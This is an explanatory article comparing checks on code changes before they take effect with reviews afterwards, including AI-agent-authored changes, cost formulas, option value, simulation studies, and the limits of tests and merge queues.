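# Checking automated code changes before they take effect or reviewing them afterwards

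## What are the two controls, and when does a change take effect?

A software organisation keeps its product's source code in a repository, a shared store that records every edit and its author. Normally, a programmer or a program proposes an edit to the official version, and the organisation decides whether to accept it. Each proposed edit is a *change*, which the code-hosting site GitHub calls a pull request and Meta calls a diff.

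Organisations have two controls over changes. *Pre-change verification* covers every check that must pass before a change takes effect, such as a set of tests or a colleague's approval. *Post-change audit* covers every check made after it takes effect, including people reading the code later, further tests, and monitoring of the running system. Most large organisations use both, and must decide which changes need verification and which need only an audit.

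That question has become pressing because AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can now produce changes faster than people can read them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in changes per developer at Meta to these agents, and reports that the share of changes reviewed within a day is falling.

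### One change, from task to user

One example is a small documentation fix at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A page implied that an Admin key, a kind of access credential, could retrieve usage data for the Pro and Team plans, which confused a customer. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), a product manager asked the agent Claude Tag whether anyone was already fixing the page, and the agent opened a pull request with a correction. An automated reviewer found no blocking problem, a documentation reviewer signed off, an approval agent applied the team's written policy, and the correction was in the main version that evening. Anthropic told this story to showcase tools it was launching, but the steps are ordinary.

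An author, whether a person or a program, begins by editing a separate copy of the code, usually on a *branch*, which is kept apart from the main version. The author can run tests on this copy, and a mistake in it harms nobody else. On the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code). Another agent then reads the edit without the first agent's context. This account of the team's process comes from @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a post that Anthropic published in October 2026.

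The author then opens the pull request, which is a request to add the branch's changes to the main version. Its page shows the old and new lines and collects comments and test results. Opening it usually starts *continuous integration* (CI), in which a server builds the software with the change and runs the project's tests. Continuous Delivery's *On DVCS, continuous integration, and feature branches* (2011) defines the aim as learning within a few minutes whether a change has broken the system. CI is a *gate*, a check that blocks a change until it passes, only if the repository's owners make it one. GitHub's *Deploying code* lists the usual requirements: certain checks must pass, reviewers or the owners of the affected code must approve, and the author must resolve any conflict with other people's edits.

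In review, someone or something other than the author reads the change and can ask for corrections. The *merge* then adds the change to the main version. In a busy repository, the main version may have changed since the tests ran, and two changes that each pass alone can fail together. A *merge queue* guards against this by retesting changes in order against the latest main version before merging them.

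Once a change to a documentation page is merged, little remains except to publish the new text. If the agent had instead changed the software to show a clear error message for the wrong kind of key, the merged code would be in the repository but not yet in use. *Deployment* installs the new version on the machines that run the software. *Release* comes next, and Nadel, in *10 key terms and concepts*, defines it as exposing the deployed code to users. A cautious team starts with a *canary release*, which gives the new version to a small share of machines or users and compares their results with everyone else's. The team keeps monitoring errors and other measurements afterwards. If the new code rejected valid keys, engineers could *roll back* the running system to its earlier version, or *revert* the change by merging a new one that cancels it in the code. Adams and colleagues describe much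 the same path at Meta, from peer review and automated tests through canaries to engineers who watch the logs, ready to roll back.

### Which "before"?

The hypothetical error-message fix takes effect at least three times. It affects other developers when it is merged, because anyone who starts new work from the main version builds on it. If it breaks the build, it delays all of them. It affects the machines at deployment, when it may slow them down or crash them, and it reaches users at release.

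Suppose a reviewer reads the fix two days after the merge and a day before the release. The review comes after colleagues have spent two days building on a flawed function, but before any customer has encountered the flaw. It is an audit if the boundary is the merge, and verification if the boundary is the release. An organisation's statement that it checks changes "before they go in" is therefore vague unless it names the boundary.

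Shore and Warden (2021) observe in *AoAD2 Practice* that for many teams releasing is the same as deploying, because everything in the deployed branch goes straight to users. Railway, a hosting company, documents a set-up in which merging a change deploys it. Where both are true, merge, deployment and release happen together, so any check after the merge examines a change that customers already have.

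Engineers can also install a change before merging it. In GitHub's standard practice, the branch deploy model (GitHub, 2023), they install the change in production (the live system) from its branch, confirm that it works, and then merge it. To undo the change, they deploy the main version again. GitHub prefers this order because it keeps the main version fit to deploy at all times. Peer review still comes before both installation and merging. But the final validation, which comes before merging, takes place on the live system, so a fault that only this step can find may already have reached users.

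Deployment and release are most clearly separate when a team uses a *feature flag*, a switch that turns behaviour on or off without a new deployment. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) illustrates this with an invented game company. The program checks the flag and runs either the new code or the old. The team first switches the flag on for its own staff in the live system, then for a random 1% of users, whose behaviour it compares with that of the other 99%, and finally for everybody. While the flag is off, the new code is in production but does not run. Nadel likens it to lines that a programmer has commented out, which stay in the file but are skipped by the computer. Shore and Warden point out that when people can set flags while the software is running, the decision to release passes from programmers to business staff, so the person who makes the last decision before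 users see a change may never have looked at its code.

Code can also be fully deployed without taking effect, as happened before an outage at Google in 2025. On 29 May Google added a feature to Service Control, a system that checks requests to its cloud services against quota policies, and rolled it out region by region. The rollout did not expose the fault because, according to Google's incident report (quoted in Willison, 2025), the faulty code would run only after a certain policy change, and no such change came during the rollout. The policy change made on 12 June contained blank fields, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*, and when the code met them the program crashed repeatedly. The code therefore took effect two weeks after it was deployed, because of an edit to data that a team checking only its code would not have reviewed.

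Google concluded that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging, its test environment. That may be right, but someone would still have had to try a policy with blank fields while the flag was on, because turning on a flag does not by itself run the code behind it.

### Between verification and audit

Review tools differ on which event separates checking a change before it takes effect from reviewing it afterwards. Review Board's *What is Code Review?* uses the commit, which records an edit in the repository, and so distinguishes pre-commit from post-commit review. The *User Guide* for Phorge, an open-source review tool, uses publication, which may mean pushing the change (uploading it to the shared repository) or merging it, depending on how the team works. The guide also describes what happens by default, which is a more useful distinction than either event. If nobody acts,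 a change under review normally stays blocked, while a change under audit normally stands. Several common arrangements combine the timing of one control with the default of the other.

Meta delays the merging of changes that bots write. After such a change passes the automated checks, it "lands", Meta's word for merging, only after a configurable delay, during which a human reviewer can reject it. This is a check before merging, but as with an audit, the change can take effect without a reviewer's approval. The delay therefore protects the codebase only if someone looks at the change during that time.

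*Deferred review* is required human review that takes place after the merge. Adams and colleagues explain that at Meta, an engineer whose change passes an automated assessment may merge it immediately and have a colleague review it later, and a change that passes a stricter assessment can skip the later review too. A required review is easy to forget unless something tracks it. Phabricator's *Audit User Guide* describes a tool that tracks reviews by giving every commit a status, such as "Not Audited" or "Concern Raised", while the code goes ahead to deployment.

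A team can also merge a change behind a flag that is off and review it later. Other developers then have the code, and it may already be deployed, but users do not get the new behaviour. The flag protects users only from the code it controls. If, while adding its error message, the agent had also tidied a function that ten other features call, that edit would take effect on deployment even with the flag off.

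GitHub also allows a check between merge and deployment. A repository's owners can require a particular person's approval, or a fixed wait, before a merged change is deployed. Like a review before merging, this check prevents deployment until the requirement is met, but every developer on the project already has the code.

### Who or what does the checking

A check can happen before or after a change takes effect, and either a person or a machine can perform it. All four combinations are common. People confuse the two distinctions, usually by taking "no human reviewed it" to mean "nothing checked it".

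| | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | A required approval; a right to object during a waiting period | Deferred review; audit; an engineer on call who watches for faults |
| **Machines** | CI; an AI reviewer; a merge queue | Further tests; comparison of a canary with the rest; automatic alarms |

CI can run either before a change takes effect or afterwards. Perforce's *Models*, which documents another review tool, warns that when review starts only after the commit, the team has less chance to fix a problem before the CI system detects it.

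The web-hosting company Vercel uses a machine check before merging. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes how an agent reviews and merges more than half of all pull requests in one of the company's largest repositories, with no human reviewer. Branch protection, the rule that nothing enters the main version without approval, stayed in force. The agent's approval satisfied this rule for changes classed as low-risk, while high-risk changes still needed a person's approval. The changes the agent merged were therefore checked before they took effect, although this does not show how well the agent judges them.

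The term *auto-merge* also causes confusion. In the sense that matters for policy, it means merging by rule with no human approval at the time. But GitHub also lets an author set a pull request to merge automatically once it meets its requirements. If those include a colleague's approval, a person has approved the change, and the automation only saves someone from merging it by hand. It is also a mistake to assume that a change approved by a person has been tested, since no tests may have been run on it.

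### Where automated changes come from

Automated changes come from sources that vary widely in predictability. Among the most predictable are deterministic codemods, which are programs that make the same specified edit throughout a codebase, such as replacing every call to an outdated function with a call to its successor. Meta vets the codemod and then accepts its changes without an AI review of each diff. People still verify in advance, but they verify the rule that generates the changes instead of every change. The weakness of this approach is that an edit that is right in a thousand files may be wrong in the one file that used the old function in an unusual way.

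Dependency updates are also mechanical, though in a different sense. A dependency is a package of other people's code that a product relies on. When its makers publish a new version, a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot opens a pull request to adopt it. The visible edit may be a single version number. Nearly everything that could go wrong is in the package itself, which was written by strangers and doesn't appear in the diff. The reviewer therefore learns little from reading the change, and the team has to rely on its tests and what it knows about the supplier.

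Given the same instruction, an AI agent can edit one file correctly and introduce a subtle error in the next, so approving the instruction once does not ensure that each resulting change is correct. Meta therefore treats codemods that use a language model differently from fixed ones, and puts each of their diffs through risk scoring and automated review. It does the same for agents that work from runbooks, which are stored prompts for a particular kind of task, such as removing dead code. For these agents, it also considers each runbook's record, including how often engineers have had to revert its earlier changes.

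This sorting depends on knowing who or what wrote a change, and the authorship label is not always reliable. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that engineers may use AI assistance in changes that Meta counts as human-authored. A policy that assigns checks by author would then apply the checks meant for people's work to some of an agent's work.

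## How can the costs of checking first and checking later be compared?

A gate adds a cost to every change, whoever or whatever wrote it, while a fault adds a cost only to the few changes that contain one. A gate may delay a hundred sound changes to stop one bad one, whereas an audit lets them all through at once and the organisation then has to repair the damage from the bad one. An organisation can compare the two by using seven quantities to estimate the average cost per change under each.

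| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | The chance that a change is faulty |
| *q* | The share of faults that the gate catches |
| *a* | The share of faults that the audit catches |
| *g* | The extra cost of the gate per change, compared with the audit: delay, false alarms and any added labour |
| *H* | The harm a fault does before the audit finds it |
| *R* | The cost of undoing the change |
| *L* | The total loss if the control misses the fault and it comes to light late |

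Suppose that a team relies on the audit alone. A faulty change costs the team *H* + *R* if the audit finds the fault and *L* if it does not, so the average cost per change is:

*p* × [*a*(*H* + *R*) + (1 − *a*)*L*]

A team that relies on the gate alone pays *g* on every change, faulty or not. A fault that the gate catches never takes effect, and a fault that it misses costs *L*. The average is:

*g* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

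Both teams still have to correct the faulty code, at roughly the same cost, so that work drops out of the comparison. The gate is cheaper when its average is the lower of the two, which after rearranging means:

***g* < *p* × [*a*(*H* + *R*) + (*q* − *a*)*L*]**

The right-hand side is the most that the gate is worth. The term *a*(*H* + *R*) is the cost of finding a fault after it has done some harm, which the organisation bears even when the audit works. The term (*q* − *a*)*L* raises the gate's value if the gate catches more faults than the audit, and lowers it if the audit catches more. When they catch equal shares, this term is zero and the limit is *p* × *a* × (*H* + *R*).

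Averages work well for an organisation that merges thousands of changes and can absorb the loss from any one of them. An organisation that could be ruined by a single failure should give the worst cases more weight than the formula does.

### Two illustrative changes

The figures in these examples are illustrative, not measurements. The first example is a styling change, such as a new button colour. Suppose 0.4% of such changes are faulty, each control catches half of the faults, and *H* + *R* averages $2,000. The gate is then worth at most 0.004 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $4 per change, which pays for 2.4 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

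A data migration is a change that moves or reshapes stored records. If 2% of migrations are faulty and *H* + *R* is $500,000, the same catch rates give a limit of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000, which pays for 50 hours of the same engineer's time.

Suppose that checking the styling change first takes a 15-minute review costing $25, and checking the migration first takes a $1,000 rehearsal on a copy of the data. On these figures, the team should review the styling change afterwards and check the migration first. The table gives the values at which changing one input alone would reverse each decision.

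| Input | Styling change: audit unless... | Data migration: verify unless... |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault, *p* | it rises from 0.4% to above 2.5% | it falls from 2% to below 0.4% |
| Catch rate of both controls | no value flips the answer | it falls from 50% to below 10% |
| Harm plus undoing, *H* + *R* | it rises from $2,000 to above $12,500 | it falls from $500,000 to below $100,000 |
| Cost of the gate, *g* | it falls from $25 to below $4 | it rises from $1,000 to above $5,000 |

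The migration's limit is 1,250 times the styling change's because a fault is 5 times as likely and would do 250 times as much harm. These factors would change with other figures, but harm has no maximum equivalent to the 100% cap on the chance of a fault. A team that can estimate only one input well should therefore usually start with the harm.

For the styling change, the cost of checking first is the input most likely to change the answer. A $25 review would not be justified even if it caught every fault, because it would be worth only $8. An automated check that costs 50 cents would be worth having even if it caught only half the faults.

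Unequal catch rates can also reverse the choice. Suppose *L* for the styling change is $20,000. If the gate catches 70% of faults and the audit 50%, the limit rises from $4 to $20. If the gate catches only 30%, the limit is minus $12, so the audit is the better choice for a team that can use only one control, even if the gate is free. A gate can catch fewer faults than an audit when the faults are hard to see in the code but obvious once customers use the changed software.

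#### What goes into the cost of the gate

The labour in *g* may be small. If a colleague would read the change anyway, reading it before the merge takes about as long as reading it afterwards, so the extra cost comes mostly from delay. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023), in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, collected published expectations for how long reviewers may take. Google expects feedback within 24 working hours, while according to the guide for Linux kernel contributors, a response may take more than a week at busy times. An author can work on something else meanwhile, so a day's wait costs what the change would have been worth that day rather than a day's wages. For a styling change that brings in $5 a day, a one-day wait alone exceeds the $4 limit.

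Delay costs the most when the change is a repair. If an outage costs $1,000 an hour, spending an hour reviewing the fix adds $1,000 to *g*, even though a mistake in the fix could make the outage worse. It may therefore be better to check the same kind of edit before it takes effect normally, but afterwards in an emergency.

Kudrjavets and Rastogi also surveyed 75 developers about the trade-off. Respondents strongly opposed giving up code review, but accepted merging first and reviewing afterwards under some conditions. They considered the time from publishing a change to merging it the most useful measure of review speed. The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media and project mailing lists, and most were experienced developers. The survey recorded what this group would tolerate and did not measure the costs of either order.

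False alarms matter because nearly all changes are sound. If an automated gate wrongly blocks 5% of sound styling changes, and each block costs the author $40 of time, false alarms cost an average of about $2 per change, half of the $4 limit. If 0.4% of changes are faulty and the gate catches half of those, authors would deal with about 25 false alarms for each fault it stopped.

#### What an average can hide

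A team can estimate *p* from the share of similar changes that it later reverted, although that share leaves out faults that nobody noticed. *H* is harder to estimate because a few bad cases can dominate the average. Suppose 99 faulty styling changes cost $500 each, and the hundredth costs $150,500 because it hides the payment button. The average is $2,000, as in the example, but none of the changes costs close to that. If the team can recognise the changes that touch the payment page, it should calculate their limit separately. At the same fault and catch rates, the gate is worth about $300 for each of those changes and about $1 for each of the others.

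Some evidence suggests that the value of a check is concentrated in this way even within a single change. *An Industrial Case Study on Shrinking Code Review Changesets through Remark Prediction* (2018) used a medium-sized company's past reviews to predict which parts of a change would draw a reviewer's remark. According to Baum, one of the researchers, the company could have skipped 25% of the parts and still received about 99% of the remarks. Much of the saving came from simple rules about code syntax. Noise in the data prevented better predictions, and some of the company's developers opposed the approach. Remarks are also a poor measure of harm, since a reviewer may comment on a badly named variable and overlook a fault that loses data.

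### Harm that no undo removes

Organisations often sort changes by whether they can be undone. In the formula, irreversibility is the harm that remains after a change is undone. A revert can restore the old code, but it cannot recall an email that the new code has already sent to every customer.

Suppose a faulty migration does all its damage the moment it runs, and nobody can repair any of it. Finding the fault the next day then saves no more than finding it a month later, so *H* + *R* equals *L*, and the limit on *g* becomes *p* × *q* × *L*. This limit doesn't depend on the audit's catch rate, so a better audit doesn't weaken the case for a gate. If the permanent loss is $500,000 and the gate catches half the faults, the gate is worth $5,000 whether the audit finds 50% of the remaining faults or all of them.

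At the other extreme, the audit finds faults within seconds and the team can undo them at almost no cost. *H* + *R* is then close to zero, and the limit becomes *p* × (*q* − *a*) × *L*. The gate is worth paying for only if it catches faults that the audit would miss. Most changes lie between these extremes, and for many of them harm grows with the time to detection. A fault that costs $200 an hour does $2,000 of harm in ten hours and $100 in half an hour. For these changes, faster detection is as good a reason to drop a gate as a safer kind of change.

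#### The value of waiting

Checking a change before it takes effect can be worthwhile because it finds a fault. Delay can also be worthwhile before anyone finds a fault, if it gives the organisation time to learn something that would change its decision. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it. An owner who preserves the land now can still develop it later, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. Henry reached a similar result the same year.

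The OECD defines the resulting *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more. The argument holds even for someone who does not dislike risk and cares only about the average outcome.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer wants to delete an old database table, which would save $1,000. There is a 2% chance that a forgotten program still needs the table at the end of each quarter, in which case the deletion would cost $40,000. The expected loss is $800, so deleting the table today has an expected net benefit of $200, and an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it.

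The engineer could instead wait until the end of the quarter, at a cost of $100, and see whether any program reads the table. In 98 cases out of 100, no program does, and the engineer deletes the table for a net gain of $900. In the other two, the engineer keeps the table and loses only the $100. The average gain is $880, which is $680 more than from deleting the table today, so a decision can pass a cost-benefit test and still be premature.

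The advantage depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", meaning that information arrives over time whether or not the owner develops the land. The end of the quarter meets this assumption, because the forgotten program will run whatever the engineer does. Many changes don't meet it. For example, nobody learns more about a pull request while it sits unread in a queue for three days. Waiting is valuable only if someone uses the time to test or read the change, or if a relevant event occurs.

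Some facts about a change can be learned only by running it, so postponing the change also postpones the information. It may then be better to act on a small scale. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the owner can choose among many levels of development instead of all or nothing. Software teams often have that choice. An engineer who makes the table unavailable for three months without deleting it will learn of any program that needs it, and can restore access in minutes.

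Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related this work to a later theory of business investment by Dixit and Pindyck, who also found a positive option value where uncertainty and irreversibility occur together. A company faces much the same problem when it is about to build a specialised factory that it cannot easily use for anything else.

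#### One-way and two-way doors

Software managers more often know the idea from Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. In a letter to shareholders reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), Bezos described "Type 1" decisions as one-way doors, which are consequential and irreversible or nearly so. He wanted people to make these decisions slowly and after consultation. "Type 2" decisions are two-way doors, because people can go back if they dislike the result. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, Bezos complained that growing organisations tend to apply the heavy process to both types, which makes them slow, averse to risk and less inventive. In the following year's letter, Amazon's *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he recommended using a light process for reversible decisions and making most decisions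 with about 70% of the information one would like.

The complaint is about *g*. A company that puts a $25 gate on every $4 change loses a little each time, and nobody notices because each loss is small. Bezos offered this as a principle of management and did not measure its effect. It also needs some care as a rule for software changes, because a change that is easy to reverse can still do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, a faulty setting that stops a payment system for an hour may take ten seconds to undo. *R* is tiny, but *H* may be enormous, so the change may well deserve a gate.

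A later Amazon letter, by Bezos's successor Andy Jassy, avoids this problem by defining a two-way door more narrowly, as a decision that people can reverse with few or no ramifications. The faulty payment setting would not qualify. People sometimes forget that Bezos's Type 1 decisions must be consequential as well as irreversible. Nobody can unsend an email with a misplaced comma, but *L* is close to zero, so a gate has almost no value.

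### Using both controls

The comparison so far has assumed that an organisation must choose between checking changes before they take effect and reviewing them afterwards, but most organisations do both. The value of each control is then only what it adds to the other.

Of 1,000 of the illustrative migrations, 20 are faulty. If a fault costs $500,000 when the audit finds it and $1 million when the audit misses it, each fault found saves $500,000. Without the gate, the audit would find 10 of the 20 faults and save $5 million, or $5,000 per migration. The gate catches half of the faults before they take effect, which leaves 10 for the audit. If the audit still finds half of the faults that reach it, it saves $2,500 per migration, so its value halves even though its detection rate is unchanged.

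Faults that slip past the gate are often harder for the audit to find than other faults, because they were hard to see in the first place. The calculation above assumes they are no harder to find. If both controls tend to miss the same faults, the audit may find only 1 of the remaining 10, and its value falls to $500 per migration. If it misses all 10, it is worth nothing, even though it would catch half of all faults when used alone.

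Let *m* be the share of the gate's misses that the audit catches. Adding the audit is justified if its value, *p* × (1 − *q*) × *m* × (*L* − *H* − *R*), exceeds what it costs to run. A team that measures only the audit's overall catch rate will overestimate *m* if the gate and the audit have the same weaknesses.

For the same money, an organisation will often gain more from adding a mediocre control that misses different faults than from adding a second good one that resembles the first. Two people who read the same lines of code are likely to overlook some of the same things, and so are two AI reviewers that run on the same model. Repeating the pre-merge tests after the merge adds little unless the surrounding code has changed. Watching more regions would not have exposed the fault behind Google's 2025 outage, but a different kind of check, such as trying unusual inputs, might have.

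If a team already has an audit, adding a gate can prevent both faults that the audit would have found late and faults it would have missed. If the gate and the audit miss faults independently, the gate is worth *q* times the audit-only cost. For the migrations, this is 0.5 × 0.02 × $750,000 = $7,500 each. That is more than the $5,000 in the earlier comparison because the team keeps the audit instead of replacing it with the gate.

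### Later work built on a faulty change

While a faulty change stays in the main version, other developers may call a flawed function, copy its pattern into another file, or write tests that treat its wrong answer as correct. To undo the change, the team must then also find and repair this later work. *R* therefore grows with time, even if the code has not reached any customers.

Suppose that reverting a flawed function costs $500 on the day it is merged, and that each day afterwards five new changes come to depend on it, each costing $200 to repair. After two days, undoing the function costs $500 + (10 × $200) = $2,500. After ten working days, it costs $10,500. A deferred review within hours can therefore avoid much more of this cost than an equally good review a fortnight later. Delay matters less for the styling change, because little other code depends on the colour of a button.

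This dependence also increases the cost of the gate. While a change waits for approval, anyone whose task needs it must wait too, or build on a version that the reviewer may still reject. A gate on a widely used function therefore delays several people, just as a fault in that function causes rework for several people. The formula treats each change separately, so it cannot show whether the delays outweigh the rework across a team.

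### What a simulation of whole teams found

In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) used a discrete-event simulation to compare the costs of checking first and checking later. This kind of program represents a process as a series of events, such as the start of a task or the end of a review, and calculates what follows from each. The simulated teams worked in an agile way, taking on small pieces of work one after another. The researchers ran the simulation with human review either before or after each commit to the shared repository, and varied conditions such as the number of developers and their skill.

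In *Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a discussion on a site for programmers, Baum, posting as Tobias B. (2016), explained that the team measured the amount of work finished after three simulated years, the number of bugs that customers found, and the time from starting a piece of work to delivering it. In many situations, reviewing before commit and reviewing after it differed too little in output and quality for the choice to matter in practice.

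Where quality differed, reviewing afterwards had some advantage, because other developers used the unreviewed code in the meantime and came across its faults. This raises the audit's catch rate *a* but interrupts those developers' work. Output was somewhat higher with reviewing afterwards in small teams, and with reviewing first in large or unskilled ones. Reviewing first could also lengthen delivery times when other tasks had to wait for the review.

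From these results the researchers drew rules of thumb. A team with an established review process should usually leave it alone. It should move review after the commit if delivery takes too long, and before the commit if faults that slip through disrupt other developers too often. A team that is starting to review code should do it first in any of these situations:

- People outside the team, who have no right to commit code themselves, contribute changes.
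- The team tends to neglect its own procedures, and a tool that blocks unreviewed code would impose some discipline.
- The team releases so often that unreviewed code could easily reach customers.
- The team is large and can tolerate or avoid the longer delivery times.

Otherwise, the rules favour reviewing afterwards, especially if the team is small and skilled. Baum also suggested looking for ways to combine the two, which the researchers had not formally studied.

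As the rule about neglected procedures suggests, any estimate of *a* can be too high because reviewers may not read every change. If a reviewer would find 60% of faults but reads only half of the changes, the audit's real catch rate is 30%.

The simulation's inputs were its weak point. According to the published abstract, the model was validated with practitioners' feedback and, in part, with industrial data. But Baum said in the discussion that the check against real data was very limited, and that many inputs had no measured values from a real project. The main test was to show the model to several practitioners. Two of them examined it in more detail, one used to reviewing changes before they take effect and the other used to reviewing them afterwards. Baum added that with better data, the researchers would probably have analysed the data instead of building a model.

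The main finding is still plausible, because the cost formula leads to a similar one. If the same people read the same code with the same care, *q* and *a* are nearly equal and *g* is mostly delay. Where faults do modest harm and reviewers respond promptly, both sides of the inequality are small, so it matters little whether review comes before or after the change takes effect. But the finding is about a team's whole flow of work over three years, so it doesn't justify running a migration unreviewed when a fault in it would destroy customers' records. The simulated teams also consisted of people. Where AI agents produce changes faster than reviewers can check them, reviews will start later, and requiring review first will delay more tasks.

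*The Why When What and How* (2023), a more recent simulation study of machine checks, examined predictive CI, in which a statistical model forecasts the result of a test run so that the team can skip some runs. Predictive CI reduced the time spent by up to 36.8% and the average wait before a CI run by 90.5%, even after counting the effects of false predictions and the work of tracing defective commits afterwards. Projects with more frequent commits gained more, while the predictor's accuracy was not strongly correlated with the time saved. In these simulations, the benefit of skipping a check depended heavily on how busy the project was, so a team that copies the policy of a busier project may save much less.

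## What can automated checks before merging establish?

An automated check is usually the least demanding way to screen a change before merging, because it uses computing time rather than an engineer's attention. Its value depends on the share of faults it catches, which varies greatly with the kind of fault. A pass means only that none of the project's checks failed, so the change may still be wrong in a way they don't test for.

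### What each kind of check can find

Suppose a shop gives refunds up to and including the 30th day after a purchase. An agent writes a function that allows a refund if *fewer than* 30 days have passed, so a customer who asks on day 30 is refused. The table shows whether each of the usual checks would catch this fault.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Would it find the refund fault? |
|---|---|---|
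| Compiler and type checker | The pieces of the program fit together, and each function receives the kind of data it expects | No, because the faulty code correctly compares two numbers |
| Linter | The code has none of the suspicious patterns on the linter's list, such as an unused variable | No, because "fewer than" is an ordinary comparison |
| Unit tests, which call one function with chosen inputs | The function gives the expected answers for those inputs | Only if a test tries day 30 |
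| Integration tests, which run several parts together | The parts work together in the situations tried, such as sending a refund to a card | Only if one of the situations falls on day 30 |
| Security scanner | The code matches no known dangerous pattern, and its packages are not on a list of vulnerable ones | No |
| Formal proof | The code meets a written specification for every possible input | Yes, if the specification states the rule correctly |

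A security scanner can find code that inserts text typed by a customer directly into a database command, because that pattern is dangerous almost anywhere. It is much less likely to detect that one customer can open another's receipts, because each business sets its own rules about who may see what. A formal proof covers every input, but someone has to first write the specification mathematically, which few teams do for ordinary software. If the specification also contains the mistaken "fewer than 30 days" rule, the proof will confirm that the code follows it.

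*Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), a practitioner's article, makes a similar distinction, based on experience rather than measurement. Deterministic tools reliably find duplicated code, excessive complexity and style violations. Neither they nor AI reviewers reliably find misdiagnosed problems, unneeded features or misunderstood instructions.

A test also cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of agents' merged code the projects' existing tests ran. The tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines, so a pass showed at most that the change had not broken something else. Half of the agents' pull requests that changed code did not change any tests.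 Error handling had some of the worst coverage, and tests missed more than 80% of its lines in both languages. This code runs only when something has gone wrong, so a fault in it can stay hidden for a long time.

Even these figures overstate how much the tests check, because a test can run a line without detecting a fault in it. For example, a test that requests a refund on day 10 runs the faulty comparison and passes, and a coverage tool counts that line as covered.

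### Two changes that pass alone and break together

Test results apply only to the version of the code they ran on. Suppose one agent renames the function `days_since` to `days_between` and updates every call to it. Another agent, starting from the same main version, adds a sales report that calls `days_since`. The first agent's tests pass because its copy has no calls to the old name, and the second agent's tests pass because its copy still has the old function. The two changes edit different files, so version control reports no conflict. After both are merged, the report calls a function that no longer exists.

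In a compiled language, the build now fails for everyone who starts work from the main version. In Python, the program may start normally and crash only when someone opens the report.

A merge queue prevents this by testing the changes in order. If the renaming comes first, the queue tests the main version with the renaming, then with both changes. The first test passes and the renaming merges. The second fails, so the queue removes the report, and its author corrects one word. However, the queue can only apply the checks it has. If the report is in Python and no check looks at that call, the broken combination will still pass.

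Testing one change at a time would be too slow for a busy repository. GitHub's merge queue and GitLab's merge train therefore test several changes at once, up to a set number, according to *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (2025). Each test assumes that the changes ahead in the queue will pass. If one of them fails, the queue must retest the changes behind it, which causes long delays when failures are common.

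Uber built a queue that can test the report both with and without the renaming, so that a result is ready whether the renaming passes or fails (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *CI at Scale*). If both tests give the same result, the order of the two changes does not matter, and a quick change can merge ahead of a slow one. But the number of possible builds doubles with each conflicting change ahead, from four for the third change in line to 512 for the tenth, so Uber uses statistical models to choose the builds it is most likely to need.

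Wrong guesses about which builds will be needed waste a lot of computing. Uber's queue was abandoning an estimated 40–65% of builds before they finished. After engineers added predictions of build time and stopped running builds that were unlikely to be needed, CI resource use fell by about 53% and the 95th-percentile wait fell by 37%. These are Uber's measurements of its own system.

#### Testing changes in batches

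A queue can also save computing by testing several changes together as a batch and merging them all if the batch passes. If 2% of changes are faulty, and faults occur independently, a batch of 20 passes with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. When a batch fails, the queue has to find the culprit. The simplest method is to test each of its changes separately. With batches of *n* changes and a fault rate of *p*, the average number of test runs per 100 changes is then:

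100 × [1/*n* + 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Testing every change separately from the start would take 100 runs.

| Batch size | Batches that pass, 2% faulty | Runs per 100 changes, 2% faulty | Batches that pass, 10% faulty | Runs per 100 changes, 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 27 | 43% | 69 |
| 20 | 67% | 38 | 12% | 93 |
| 50 | 36% | 66 | 0.5% | 101 |

When 2% of changes are faulty, testing them in batches of eight takes the fewest test runs. Larger batches fail more often, and finding the faulty changes then takes more runs than the larger size saves. At a 10% fault rate, batches of 50 take more runs than testing each change separately. A team whose agents' changes fail more often than its engineers' should therefore use smaller batches for the agents' changes.

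Batching also causes delays, because a failed batch of 20 contains about 19 sound changes on average, and they all have to wait. Repeatedly splitting the batch in half can find a single faulty change in fewer runs than testing each change separately. Changes that clash only with each other, like the renaming and the report, pass when tested separately, so the queue must still test the final combination.

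### Why large companies do not run every test before merging

More than 4,000 engineers at Uber submit tens of thousands of changes a month. If a company had 20,000 changes a month and its full set of tests took 50 machine-hours, running every test on every change would take a million machine-hours a month. Most of that time would be spent repeating tests that the change could not affect.

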